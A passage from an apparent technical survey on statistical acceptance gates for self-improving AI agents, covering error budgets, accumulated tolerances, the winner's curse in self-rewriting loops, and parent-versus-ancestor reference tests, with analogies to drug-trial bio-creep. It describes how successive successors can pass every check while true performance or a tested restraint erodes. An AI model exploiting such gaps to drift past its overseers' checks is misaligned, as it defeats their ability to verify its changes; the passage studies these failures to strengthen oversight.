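The window keeps failures rare in any one period, but it doesn't limit their total number as the chain grows. If a single failure is permanent, the window protects the agent only by making that failure likely to come later.

The remaining option, which Gao and colleagues chose, is to limit the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, meaning they lose at least ε relative to the parent. They call this expected share the false evolution rate, and a run with no accepted updates counts as zero. Their gate, TRUST, starts with a budget q for the whole run. If it has already accepted R updates, a test with failure probability δₖ uses only δₖ/(R + 1) of the budget. With a budget of 0.30 over 30 rounds, each round uses 0.01 by default, so the first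 test has a failure probability of 0.01, and a test after nine acceptances has one of 0.10, unless a preset maximum is lower.

This discount is safe because a bad update accepted after R others is one of at least R + 1 accepted updates, so it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of bad updates. It is accepted with probability at most δₖ, so its expected contribution is at most δₖ/(R + 1), which is exactly the amount counted against q for that test. These amounts never total more than q, so the expected share doesn't exceed q either.

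If every candidate is bad, a single acceptance makes the share of bad updates among those accepted 100%. The limit q on that share therefore also limits the chance of accepting anything, and the gate is as strict as one with an ordinary budget of q. It loosens only as it accepts updates. TRUST also uses a language model to identify candidates that look promising and gives them a larger part of the budget. A poor judgement wastes budget but doesn't break the guarantee, because TRUST fixes the failure probability before the test begins.

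### Simulated chains with known effects

Simulations can measure how much extra testing a budget requires and how many errors it prevents, because the true effect of every change is known. In a small numerical benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared the budgeted gate with one that held each test to 0.05. Neither made a false acceptance in 2,000 chains of 40 rounds, even in the setting where quick screening usually made one. In that setting, the unbudgeted gate finished with a success rate of 77.68% and used 2,634 pairs per chain, while the budgeted gate finished at 77.66% and used 2,848. The budget had no visible benefit on this benchmark, though zero errors in 2,000 chains is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%.

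The difference is larger in the artificial settings described earlier. A candidate could bring a strong gain, a weak gain of 0.05, no change or a loss of 0.10. Wu and colleagues set the strong gain to either 0.25 or 0.10. The table gives results for the two settings in which earlier gains did not affect later proposals. Final utility is the sum of the true effects of all accepted changes.

| Strong gain | Gate | Chains with a false acceptance | Real improvements accepted per chain | Final utility |
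|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.303 |
| 0.25 | Budget of 0.05 | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.254 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | Budget of 0.05 | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

With strong gains of 0.25, the budget reduced final utility by about 4% and required 20% more observations. With gains of 0.10, it reduced utility by three quarters. Part of that loss comes from the stake of one fifth, which works poorly for small gains.

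Nearly all of the unbudgeted gate's false acceptances were changes with no effect, and it accepted a harmful change in at most one of 2,000 chains in each setting. A change with no effect would not count as a failure under a certificate with a tolerance, so for that kind of certificate, the budget in these simulations gave up real progress to prevent very little harm. But this result depends on the mix of candidates. A proposer whose bad changes were only slightly harmful would be a much harder test for the gates, because small losses are nearly as hard to tell from improvements as changes that do nothing.

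### Experiments with language-model agents

In the PACE experiments of June 2026, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction in the prompt of an agent that solved grade-school math problems. Removing it was the only large improvement available. Over five runs with each of two small models, a greedy rule that kept any higher-scoring change accepted 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and a later check classed 30% to 42% of them as false. PACE accepted only the removal of the planted instruction in each run. The two rules reached the same accuracy on the smaller model, but on the larger one accuracy rose by 0.74 with PACE and by 0.54 with the greedy rule, whose results varied widely between runs.

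PACE's caution reduced its gain when the improvement was smaller. With a milder planted instruction, removal was worth about 0.18, and PACE gained 0.14 on average. The greedy rule gained the full 0.18, though 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful. ZayxShawn decided against a whole-run correction that limits the share of false acceptances. With that limit at 0.01, the gate missed the planted improvement entirely, even when removing the instruction was worth 0.57.

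When there was no real improvement to find, the greedy rule made the 13 to 21 spurious changes per run reported earlier, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. On two other benchmarks, one of them in science, the rule made 12 to 16 changes per run. *Masked Erosion* (2026) gives an explanation. If an edit has no effect and the two versions tie with probability π, the edited version scores higher with probability (1 − π)/2. In the paper's experiments, a greedy gate accepted 40% of edits that had no effect, and a paired test accepted 1.3%.

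For self-improving agents, most of the benefit comes from using a proper paired test at all. Choosing between a limit per decision and a limit for the whole chain matters less in short runs, which are what the experiments use.

In the TRUST experiments, Gao and colleagues directly compared the types of gate on three benchmarks with two language models, using five runs of 30 rounds for each of the six combinations. The agents began with deliberate weaknesses for updates to repair. Each round tested one candidate on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, and the researchers used a separate set of 300 tasks to check whether accepted updates had helped. The averages over the six combinations were as follows.

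| Gate | Accepted updates that were no better | Final gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 |

TRUST accepted far fewer useless updates than the greedy rule. PACE had a slightly lower share of useless updates than TRUST, but it offers no guarantee for the whole run. TRUST gained more than PACE in all six combinations. The greedy rule gained more than TRUST in two of them and finished only 1.2 points behind on average, because it also accepted far more of the real improvements, 38% to 60% compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST. But the greedy rule was less stable, and its largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 4.96 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

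Gao and colleagues also ran two gates with a total error budget, modelled on the Statistical Gödel Machine. One never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all 30 runs. The small samples explain much of this. Even with a generous total budget of 0.5, a Hoeffding test on 40 tasks requires a candidate to beat its parent by 32 points in the first round and by 52 in the last. The exact binomial test that Wu and colleagues used on their image classifier would be less demanding, so the results reflect the small sample and the worst-case inequality more than error budgets in general.

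TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than its results. It guarantees that, in expectation, at most 30% of accepted updates lose 10 points or more, provided that its correction for reused tests is large enough. If a run accepted ten updates, three could each lose 10 points without exceeding that share, and losses of 9 points would not count. The measured rate of 2.78% is based on a stricter definition that includes any update that fails to improve, but it describes six combinations of 30 rounds each and is not a bound for other agents.

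A fixed budget can also require so many samples that an agent's designer leaves it out. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes SEA, a coding agent with a gate for changes to its own tools and instructions. The gate gives the kth test a share of δ/[3.39 k ln²(k + 1)] from a fixed budget δ, and the shares add up to δ over an endless chain. In the long run these shares shrink a little more slowly than δ/[k(k + 1)], and by the thousandth test they reduce the number of samples needed by about a tenth.

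In a trial on 52 programming tasks, the gate accepted no edits. The agent solved 36 tasks with the gate and 29 in a control run without it, but since the agent had not changed, the difference was chance. Sengupta, who designed the system, left the gate out of the full version because each gated round took about 90 minutes, while everything else combined took about seven. Sengupta also does not prove that the budget still holds when the agent proposes its own edits and each edit changes the data on which the agent is judged.

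## How tolerances and measurement errors add up over generations

A true certificate still allows a successor to be worse than its parent by up to the tolerance ε. Let Jₖ be the true expected score of generation k on one fixed distribution of tasks. If certificate k is true, then Jₖ − Jₖ₋₁ ≥ −ε. Adding these inequalities from generation 1 to generation n cancels every score in between and leaves

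Jₙ − J₀ ≥ −nε.

The certificates don't imply a stronger bound, because a chain that loses exactly ε in every generation satisfies all of them. With ε = 0.02, a chain that starts at 0.90 can fall to 0.50 after 20 generations and to zero after 45, even if every certificate is true.

If a real gate uses small samples, losses close to ε are hard to repeat. Under the simple gate with half-width w, a successor with a true loss of ε − w passes about half the time, so when w equals ε, a successor must be about as good as its parent to pass that often. In that case, if the gate uses 23,000 pairs and the two agents disagree on a tenth of the tasks, a successor that is 0.002 worse passes about one time in six. If a proposer keeps submitting such successors, the losses can still add up to 0.2 over a hundred accepted generations.

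Larger samples make this worse if the tolerance stays the same. With 92,000 pairs, the half-width is 0.01, and successors that are 0.01 worse than their predecessors pass about half the time. A hundred such successions are enough to reduce a perfect score to zero.

Losses add up this quickly only if the changes all go in the same direction, so something other than the score has to favour slightly worse successors. Running cost could easily do that. If the proposer looks for cheaper successors and each saving slightly reduces accuracy, every generation will use up some of its tolerance. If the true changes were independent and averaged zero, gains and losses would partly cancel, and the total would typically grow only with the square root of n.

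### Measurement error grows more slowly

An agent could estimate how far generation n has moved from generation 0 by adding up the measured differences, D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ. If the errors in these differences are independent, average zero and each have standard deviation s, their variances add up to ns², so the error in the total has a standard deviation of s√n. After 100 generations, that standard deviation is ten times that of a single comparison, while the total permitted loss is a hundred times the tolerance for one generation.

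Guaranteed bounds also grow with √n. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the running total, gives a half-width of w√n at a single failure probability δ for the final total. This holds even when each successor depends on earlier results, as long as its tasks are fresh. For 100 generations with w = 0.02, the agent can rule out a true total more than 0.2 below the measured one. The certificates alone would allow a loss of 2.0, which is more than the whole scale. Adding tolerances gives such a weak result because it ignores the measured size of each loss.

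A running total reveals losses but does not prevent them. Its scores must come from tests other than those used to decide which successors to accept. A gate is more likely to accept candidates whose measurement errors raised their scores, so the scores of accepted candidates are too high on average, even if the gate used fresh tasks. To avoid this bias, the agent can score each accepted successor again on new tasks and add only the second score to the total.

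### Selection for lucky scores

Picking the best of several candidates adds more bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculated its size for a loop that tests K candidates per generation on fresh tasks. Let a be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e the standard deviation of their individual measurement errors. If both are normally distributed, the measured gain of the top-scoring candidate overstates its true gain by an average of

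κe²/√(a² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If the candidates are equally good, a is zero and the overstatement is κe, because only luck separates them. If their true differences are much larger than the errors, the overstatement is small.

This bias has the same sign in every generation, so it grows in proportion to n. The table compares it with the other two quantities for a tolerance of 0.02 and an error of 0.002 per comparison. An error of that size is about what you get from 23,000 pairs when 10% of them disagree. The last column assumes that the agent picks the best of four equally good candidates each time.

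| Generations | Permitted loss | Typical error of the running total, no selection | Average overstatement, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.020 | 0.206 |

Selection can also turn measurement error into real losses. Suppose every candidate is truly 0.01 worse than its parent, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the agent adopts any candidate that scores higher than its parent on fresh tasks. With one candidate per generation, the agent adopts about 31 candidates in 100 generations. Their measured gains average 0.013, so the agent records a total improvement of 0.40 while its true score falls by 0.31. With four candidates per generation whose errors are independent, at least one beats the parent in 77% of generations, and the true loss rises to 0.77. Hu and Tang's Proposition 3 describes the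 general pattern, in which true performance drifts steadily downwards while every adopted change shows a measured gain. Requiring more evidence before adoption slows the drift.

The experiments used language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving grade-school math problems. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small test set. The researchers measured true effects on a separate set of 600 items. In runs where they scored every candidate on this set, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation were real improvements.

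In a preregistered study with eight runs per setting, the final test score exceeded accuracy on the separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Hu and Tang adjusted the formula because the loop adopts only measured gains. They then predicted that, with 16 items, the measured gains from first-generation changes would be too high by an average of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. In individual settings, the prediction was off by several points.

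These loops reused the same test items in every generation, so the reported gains add up to the last score minus the first, and the total error depends only on the errors in those two scores. A parent that scored high by luck is also harder to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and found evidence consistent with it, though they did not isolate its effect. The overstatement rose over the first few generations and, with 16 items, averaged 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20.

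The experiments also did not show true performance falling steadily from generation to generation. In the setting where an exploratory study had shown losses, the preregistered loops with 16 items ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, which is within the margin of error. Their test scores still rose by 12.5 points, so the experiments do confirm that selected scores are too optimistic.

### The cost of bounding the total loss

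To keep the total permitted loss finite in an endless chain, an agent can shrink the tolerances in the same way as the failure probabilities. With εₖ = ε/[k(k + 1)], the tolerances add up to at most ε. But the number of tests depends on the square of the tolerance:

nₖ = 2 ln(1/δₖ)/εₖ² = 2 ln(1/δₖ) × k²(k + 1)²/ε².

The factor is (1 × 2)² = 4 for generation 1 and (100 × 101)², or about 102 million, for generation 100. Generation 100 therefore needs about 25 million times as many tests as generation 1, and the smaller failure probability multiplies this by another 3.3.

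If the agent knows that the chain will last K generations, it can give each one a tolerance of ε/K. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, each generation then needs K² times as many tests as a single certificate with tolerance ε, the whole chain needs K³ times as many, and no other division of the total tolerance needs fewer tests overall.

The next table uses a total failure probability of 0.05. In the second column, every generation has a tolerance of 0.02. In the other two, the tolerances of the whole chain add up to at most 0.02.

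| Generation k | Pairs, fixed tolerance, δₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)] | Pairs, tolerance also shrinking | Pairs per generation, equal split over k generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 | 73,800 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 38,500 | 466 million | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 61,100 | 6.2 trillion | 380 million |
| 1,000 | 84,100 | 84,000 trillion | 50 billion |

A better schedule can't remove the problem. If tolerances shrink steadily and have a finite sum, they must eventually fall faster than 1/k, so the number of tests has to grow faster than k². Tolerances are the harder constraint, because the number of tests depends only on the logarithm of the failure probability, and shrinking that probability adds growth of only about ln k. An agent can feasibly keep the chance of any false certificate at 5% for thousands of generations, but keeping the total permitted loss at 0.02 takes too many tests if it tests each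 successor only against its parent in this way.

Measurement error falls between the two. Keeping the half-width of a running total at 0.02 over K generations takes only K times as many tests per generation, because the half-width grows with √K. For 100 generations and a failure probability of 0.05, that is about 1.5 million pairs per generation, compared with 380 million when the tolerances have to add up to 0.02.

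Another test needs fewer tasks when a successor barely differs from its parent. A successor's average loss cannot exceed the share of tasks on which the two agents score differently. If that share is above ε, the chance of seeing no difference on n fresh tasks is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. So ln(1/δ)/ε tasks without a difference are enough for a certificate. At generation 100 of the open-ended schedule, this reduces the requirement from 6.2 trillion pairs to 6.2 million. But a successor that differs on one task in a million would pass only about 0.2% of the time. The test might suit a move to new hardware that reproduces the old results, but hardly any retrained network would pass it.

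### When nothing accumulates

Strict improvement on one fixed score is transitive, so if J₂ > J₁ and J₁ > J₀, then J₂ > J₀. A gate that requires an improvement every time, like that of Wu and colleagues, therefore needs to test each new agent only against its parent, as long as the gate's certificates are true.

This depends on the gate comparing average scores. A gate that instead approves whichever agent does better on more tasks can approve a chain that goes in circles. Suppose that on three equally common tasks, agent A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, agent B scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, and agent C scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. B beats A on two tasks, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. If each new agent also loses 0.01 on every task, it still beats its predecessor on two tasks, but the average score falls at every step. When each task is scored only as right or wrong, counting wins gives the same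 result as comparing averages, so this cannot happen.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* extends transitivity to amounts. Before each adoption, its gate calculates a guaranteed gain, Δₖ. It starts with the improvement on tasks where the current agent fails, subtracts the most that changes on already successful tasks could cost, and subtracts allowances for measurement error. The agent adopts a change only if Δₖ is positive. Theorem 4 assumes that the reward and the task distribution stay fixed and that the failure probabilities of all the steps add up to at most β. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

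J(final agent) − J(original agent) ≥ the sum of Δₖ over all adopted changes.

By the union bound, the chance that the agent ever adopts a change whose true gain is below its Δₖ is at most β. If it never does, the last true score minus the first is at least the sum of the Δₖ for the adopted changes, because the scores in between cancel when the gains are added.

With Δₖ = −ε, the same addition gives the loss of nε at the start of this section. It also works when gains and losses are mixed. A guaranteed gain of 0.10 would offset five later certificates with a tolerance of 0.02 each, so an agent could permit small losses as long as its guaranteed total stayed above zero. If the task distribution changes, however, the size of each change is subtracted from the total under Theorem 10 of the same work, and these deductions also add up linearly.

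A bounded score limits the number of guaranteed gains, and testing for a gain takes more runs as the remaining gap to a perfect score, u, shrinks. Theorem 5 shows that, in the worst case, the expected number of runs needed to recognize a gain of u/2 grows at least in proportion to 1/u. An agent that must keep replacing itself will eventually have to accept successors that are no better than their parents, which again requires a tolerance.

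A rising average can also hide losses on individual tasks. Suppose generation 0 solves 60 of 100 tasks, and each later generation solves three that its parent failed but fails two that its parent solved. After 20 generations the agent solves 80 tasks, and every certificate of improvement is true, but the agent may fail 20 of the 60 tasks that generation 0 could solve. If those 20 tasks tested a restraint, the agent could have lost it.

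Proposition 1 of the harness theory gives an upper bound on the average difference between the final agent and the original. The bound is the sum, over all adopted updates, of the average absolute change per task. Gains and losses both add to this sum, so it can grow with every update.

Suppose the original agent has an expected score of 0.60 and a failure rate of 40%. The gate requires a contribution of at least 0.10 from previously failed tasks and allows an average change of 0.10 on the successful ones. Even with perfect measurement, the bound is 0.82 after one update and more than 1 after two, so it then rules nothing out. The gate therefore guarantees a better average, but after two updates it doesn't guarantee which of the original agent's abilities remain.

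### Bio-creep in drug trials

In medicine, the accumulation of tolerances over successive trials is called bio-creep. When an effective treatment exists, researchers often cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. This margin is a tolerance. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, describe how drug B can prove non-inferior to drug A, and then drug C to drug B, while small losses build up that no single trial detects. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves when each generation has to match only the previous one, with some loss allowed each time.

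Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how often a treatment declared non-inferior is actually worse than the standard. They collected 174 trials with known margins and simulated each one 10,000 times, drawing the new treatment's true effect from an assumed distribution. In their moderate scenario, 69% of new treatments entering trials were worse than the standard. For the median trial, a treatment declared non-inferior still had a 56% chance of being worse.

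"Worse" here means any true loss, even one within the margin, so many of these passes would be correct. A larger trial with the same margin would not reliably reject treatments whose loss is within it.

The result depends heavily on the assumed effects. If half of the new treatments are worse to begin with, an average of 36% of those that pass are worse, and this rises to 68% if 84% are worse to begin with. Keeping the share of worse treatments at the moderate scenario's 69% but changing the size of the assumed effects gave medians between 49% and 62%. Gladstone and Vach acknowledge that two reviews of actual trials found average effects close to zero, so their optimistic scenario, in which half of the new treatments are worse, may be more realistic than the moderate one.

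In an earlier study from the same Freiburg group, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) looked for signs of creep in real results. They obtained final results for 63 of 74 completed trials from a public register. On average, the new treatments did slightly better than the standard ones, and the researchers concluded that creep was not imminent, at least on average. But they did not study chains of trials in which each winner became the next standard, and an average across medicine could hide a decline in one field.

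Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of trials in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten trials of new drugs against the current standard. To pass, a new drug had to show that it kept at least half of the standard's benefit over placebo. They estimated each drug's benefit over placebo by adding up the comparisons along the chain, and added up the variances too.

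When drug effects stayed constant from trial to trial, creep was rare. At most 6% of chains approved a drug with little or no benefit, and at most 1% approved a harmful one. When the share of patients who responded to the drugs fell steadily over the series, these rates rose to as much as 16.3% and 4.9%. The rates were highest when the analysis ignored the variance that had built up along the chain, reaching 48% for useless drugs and 36% for harmful ones. Luck in the first trial also mattered. In one setting examined closely, the first drug's estimated effect was about a fifth larger in chains that later approved a useless drug than in the others.

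In one of their settings with falling response rates, no chain approved a useless drug when new drugs came from a fixed population slightly weaker than the first drug. When new drugs were slightly weaker on average than the standard at the time, 23.3% of chains approved a useless one, even with the correct variance. An agent's successors are usually modified versions of their parent, so they resemble the second case more than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports consistent creep in simulated updates to medical software when a gate compared each version only with the latest approved one.

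Flaws in a trial can make creep more likely by making the two treatments look alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four successive treatments, each 10 percentage points less effective than the one before. If all patients take their assigned treatment, the first has a 2% chance of replacing the standard. If 30% of the patients in each group switch to the other treatment, even the fourth, which is 40 points less effective than the original standard, has a 7% chance of acceptance. A test harness that sometimes ran the parent in place of the successor would also make the two look alike.

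Lev and colleagues recommend basing the margin at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials that first showed the reference drug was effective, rather than only on its result in an earlier head-to-head trial.

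## Testing against the parent, the original or every ancestor

A test against generation 0 stops tolerances from adding up. If generation 50 passes with a tolerance of 0.02 and its certificate is true, it is at most 0.02 worse than the original, however much the generations in between gained or lost. Failure probabilities are less simple. Whether they still add up depends on which of these claims the tests have to support:

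- The current generation is within ε of the original.
- Every generation so far was within ε of the original.

A claim about the current generation needs one true certificate. A claim about the whole history needs every certificate to be true.

### Fifty generations

Suppose a chain runs for 50 generations, with scores between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.02 and a failure probability of 0.01 per test. Under the simple gate, each test takes about 23,000 pairs.

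If each generation is tested only against its parent and may lose up to 0.02, the permitted losses over 50 generations total 50 × 0.02 = 1.0, which is the whole scale. Generation 50 could therefore have any score, even if all fifty certificates are true.

If each generation is tested against the original, a reliable test of generation 50 on fresh tasks bounds its loss at 0.02 with a failure probability of 1%, even if all 49 earlier certificates are false.

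For the claim that all 50 generations were within 0.02 of the original, the union bound allows a failure probability of up to 0.5. The product formula gives 0.395 if every test is conditionally valid. Splitting a total error budget of 0.01 equally gives each test 0.0002 and raises the sample only to about 42,600 pairs per test. Parent tests can support the same claim only with a tolerance of 0.0004 per generation, which takes about 106 million pairs per test.

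| Reference | ε and δ per test | Pairs per test | Loss limit at generation 50 | Failure bound, generation 50 alone | Failure bound, all 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.02 and 0.01 | 23,000 | 1.00 (whole scale) | no information | no information |
| Original | 0.02 and 0.01 | 23,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Original | 0.02 and 0.0002 | 42,600 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Parent | 0.0004 and 0.0002 | 106 million | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

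The limit for a single generation applies only if that generation was chosen before the results came in. Someone who runs 50 generations and keeps the highest-scoring one needs the limit for all 50, because the highest score may be due to luck.

The current generation is usually the one that matters for competence at a job, but every generation matters if a single unrestrained one could do something irreversible.

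### When a rejection leaves a bad agent in place

The calculation above assumes that every candidate becomes the next generation. In practice, the gate rejects some candidates, and the agent that stays in place may be one that an earlier test passed by mistake. The 1% limit applies only to the candidate in one specified test, not to whichever agent is running afterwards.

Suppose a proposer offers 50 candidates, all more than 0.02 worse than the original, and each has a 1% chance of passing. The original keeps running until one of them passes. From then on a bad agent is always running, because each rejection keeps the current agent and each pass replaces it with another bad one. After 50 tests, the chance that a bad agent is running is 39.5%, although test 50 had only a 1% chance of a false pass.

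Good candidates lower this figure, because a good one that passes replaces any bad agent that is running. If 95% of candidates are bad and a good one passes 80% of the time, the chance that a bad agent is running is about 18% after 50 tests and levels off at 19%. If only 20% of candidates are bad, it levels off at 0.3%. In the long run, the running agent is the last candidate that passed, so the limits of 19% and 0.3% are the shares of bad candidates among those that pass, which Bayes' rule gives.

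An error budget for the whole run also covers this case, because no bad agent can be in place if no certificate in the run is false. A less demanding option is to retest the running agent on fresh tasks when someone needs to rely on it, and to go back to the original if it fails. A bad agent passes any one retest with probability at most 1%, no matter how many candidates came before. But under the simple gate with 23,000 pairs, an agent exactly as good as the original fails the retest about half the time.

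### What a fixed reference does not protect

Testing every candidate against a fixed reference limits how far performance can fall below that reference, but it doesn't protect later gains. The image classifier of Wu and colleagues gained 11.9 percentage points in its first round. A gate that compared later candidates only with the original network, at a tolerance of 0.02, would have allowed the next one to lose that entire gain and two points more.

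Comparisons with the original also become noisier as later generations diverge from it. In the same experiment, either the candidate or its parent, but not both, was right on 19.6% of the draws in the first round and on only 3.2% in the second. The second candidate and the original must therefore have differed in correctness on roughly 16% to 23% of images. For a given precision, a paired test that uses only such disagreements needs a number of pairs roughly proportional to how often they occur, so comparing the second candidate with the original would have taken five to seven times as many pairs as comparing it with its parent.

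But a chain that has improved often needs less precision, because it is easy to rule out a loss of 0.02 when the successor is truly 0.12 better than the original.

### Every ancestor, oldest first

Comparing each candidate with every ancestor protects gains as well. If generation n is within ε of all previous generations, then

Jₙ ≥ max(J₀, J₁, …, Jₙ₋₁) − ε.

The chain can then fall at most ε below the best generation it has ever had, and this limit does not grow with n.

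Feng, Emerson and Simon explain in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* why fifty comparisons per candidate do not require dividing the failure probability by fifty. Their gate runs the comparisons in a fixed order, from the oldest ancestor to the latest, each at the full failure probability δ, and stops at the first one the candidate fails.

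To see why this works, let A be the oldest ancestor that the candidate is truly worse than by more than ε. The identity of A is unknown, but it is already fixed by the history. All passes before A are correct, and a failure at A ends the sequence, so a false pass can occur only if the candidate reaches A and passes there. The chance of passing that one test is at most δ, so the chance of any false pass for this candidate is also at most δ, however many ancestors it has.

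The order of the comparisons does not affect whether a candidate is accepted or rejected. A candidate that must pass every comparison must pass the one with A, so the same limit applies. The order does matter for partial results, such as a finding that a candidate matches generations 0 to 7 but not generation 8. Such results are reliable only if the gate fixed the sequence in advance.

It also lets a gate add comparisons while a candidate waits. In the setting Feng and colleagues study, patient data arrive over time and a candidate can stay under review for several periods. The gate may approve another model in the meantime. If the planned comparisons covered only the models approved at the start, the gate would then have to drop the waiting candidate. Their gate instead adds comparisons with the other pending models at the end of the sequence, and runs them without raising the probability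 of failure.

The saving applies only within a single candidate. Each new candidate still adds its own δ to the chain's total and needs its own share of the error budget.

Testing a candidate against every ancestor takes more computation because, even if all the comparisons use the same fresh tasks, every ancestor has to attempt them. Over 50 generations with 23,000 tasks each, this requires about 30 million attempts, compared with 2.3 million for a single reference. Good candidates also have more chances to fail. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, it takes about 101,000 tasks to guarantee that a candidate exactly as good as all 50 of its ancestors has an 80% chance of passing, compared with 58,000 for one reference.

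### A reference that moves up

An agent can get much of this protection with one reference at a time. The reference starts as generation 0 and moves to a newer agent only when that agent proves, in a test with no tolerance, that it is better. Feng and colleagues call such a reference a benchmark. Strict improvement on a fixed score is transitive, so as long as these promotions rest on true certificates, each benchmark is better than the one before it. If every new generation must be within ε of the current benchmark B, then

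Jₙ ≥ J_B − ε ≥ J₀ − ε.

A chain can lose its gains until they are large enough to prove. With 23,000 pairs and a half-width of 0.02, an agent that leads the benchmark by 0.02 is promoted about half the time, and one that leads by 0.04 at least 99% of the time. A chain could therefore climb nearly 0.04 above its benchmark without a promotion and then drop to 0.02 below it. Small gains eventually count because the test measures the lead over the benchmark, not over the parent, so four gains of 0.01, none provable alone, make a lead of 0.04.

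The reference must move only to an agent proven better than the current one. If it moved to every approved generation, each agent would again be tested against its parent, and the tolerances would add up. If it moved to any agent with a higher sample score, a worse agent could become the reference by luck. Promotions also need a share of the error budget, because one false promotion can lower the floor for every later generation.

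Feng and colleagues' own design uses benchmarks to set how strict the gate is. Candidates still have to match every approved ancestor, but each new benchmark restores some of the error budget. The gate limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. Dividing by the number of approvals would let a developer inflate the denominator by alternating between two models that are each an acceptable replacement for the other. The number of benchmarks is harder to inflate because two models cannot each be better than the other.

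### Simulated updates to medical software

Feng and colleagues compared these references in simulations of diagnostic software, with 50 runs per setting. They scored each model on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than 0.05 worse than the reference on either measure and better on at least one.

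The parent-only and original-only gates tested each candidate at a failure probability of 0.05. One of the two ancestor gates limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 periods, and the other limited the ratio with benchmarks to 0.2.

In one setting, proposals slowly became worse. Each was 0.025 worse than the running model on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Every proposal was therefore an acceptable replacement for its parent, but two in a row lowered both measures. In another setting, proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives sensitivity; the results for specificity were almost the same.

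| Gate | Slowly worsening: updates approved | Slowly worsening: final sensitivity | Alternating: updates approved | Alternating: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 8.9 | 0.715 | 2.7 | 0.801 |
| Original only | 1.2 | 0.779 | 42.4 | 0.749 |
| Every ancestor | 1.0 | 0.778 | 1.9 | 0.799 |
| Every ancestor, with benchmarks | 0.9 | 0.777 | 1.9 | 0.799 |
| No updates | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |

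When proposals slowly worsened, testing each one only against its parent left the final model 0.073 below the unchanged model, a loss larger than the margin of 0.05. Testing only against the original reduced the loss to 0.009.

The alternating proposals reversed that ranking. The original model had a sensitivity of only 0.697, so a proposal could be well above it and still be much worse than the running model. Original-only testing approved 42 updates and lost part of the earlier gains, ending at a sensitivity of 0.749, about 0.05 below the other gates. Its guarantee still held, because the final model was better than the original.

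Parent-only testing probably did well here because both measures seem to have risen and fallen together. The gate requires an improvement on at least one measure, so a proposal that declined on both would fail. The good result therefore depends on proposals not trading one measure against the other, and the slowly worsening proposals got through by making that trade.

The gap of 0.002 between the parent-only and ancestor gates is too small to favour either. Neither ancestor gate made a bad approval in these two settings, but with zero in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% of runs. The gates differed in strictness as well as in their references. A limit of 0.2 spread evenly over 15 periods leaves each candidate about 0.013, roughly a quarter of what the single-reference gates allowed.

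This strictness slowed good updates. In a simulation where a developer kept retraining a model on growing data for 40 periods, sensitivity started at 0.574 and ended between 0.952 and 0.958 under every gate. But averaged over the run, it was 0.845 with original-only testing, 0.840 with parent-only testing and 0.825 with the ancestor gates. Approving everything gave 0.922, since almost every update helped.

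In another simulation, each proposal was 4 percentage points better than the running model on both measures. Average sensitivity was 0.779 with original-only testing, 0.771 with parent-only testing, 0.757 with benchmarks and 0.753 with the plain ancestor gate. Benchmarks had a larger effect here because rapid improvement restored error budget.

All these results assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. In further simulations, every model's performance rose and fell over time, and each proposal was worse on average than the running model. When the performance of the proposal and the running model rose and fell together, the plain ancestor gate still approved only about one update in 50 runs.

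When they moved in opposite phases, each proposal was better at some points in the cycle, and the gate approved 0.8 updates per run. Average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for a model that never changed. The gap was much wider at the end of the run (0.633 against 0.773), but that comparison depends on where in the cycle the run stopped. Adding more ancestors would not have helped, because past results did not predict which model would do better next.

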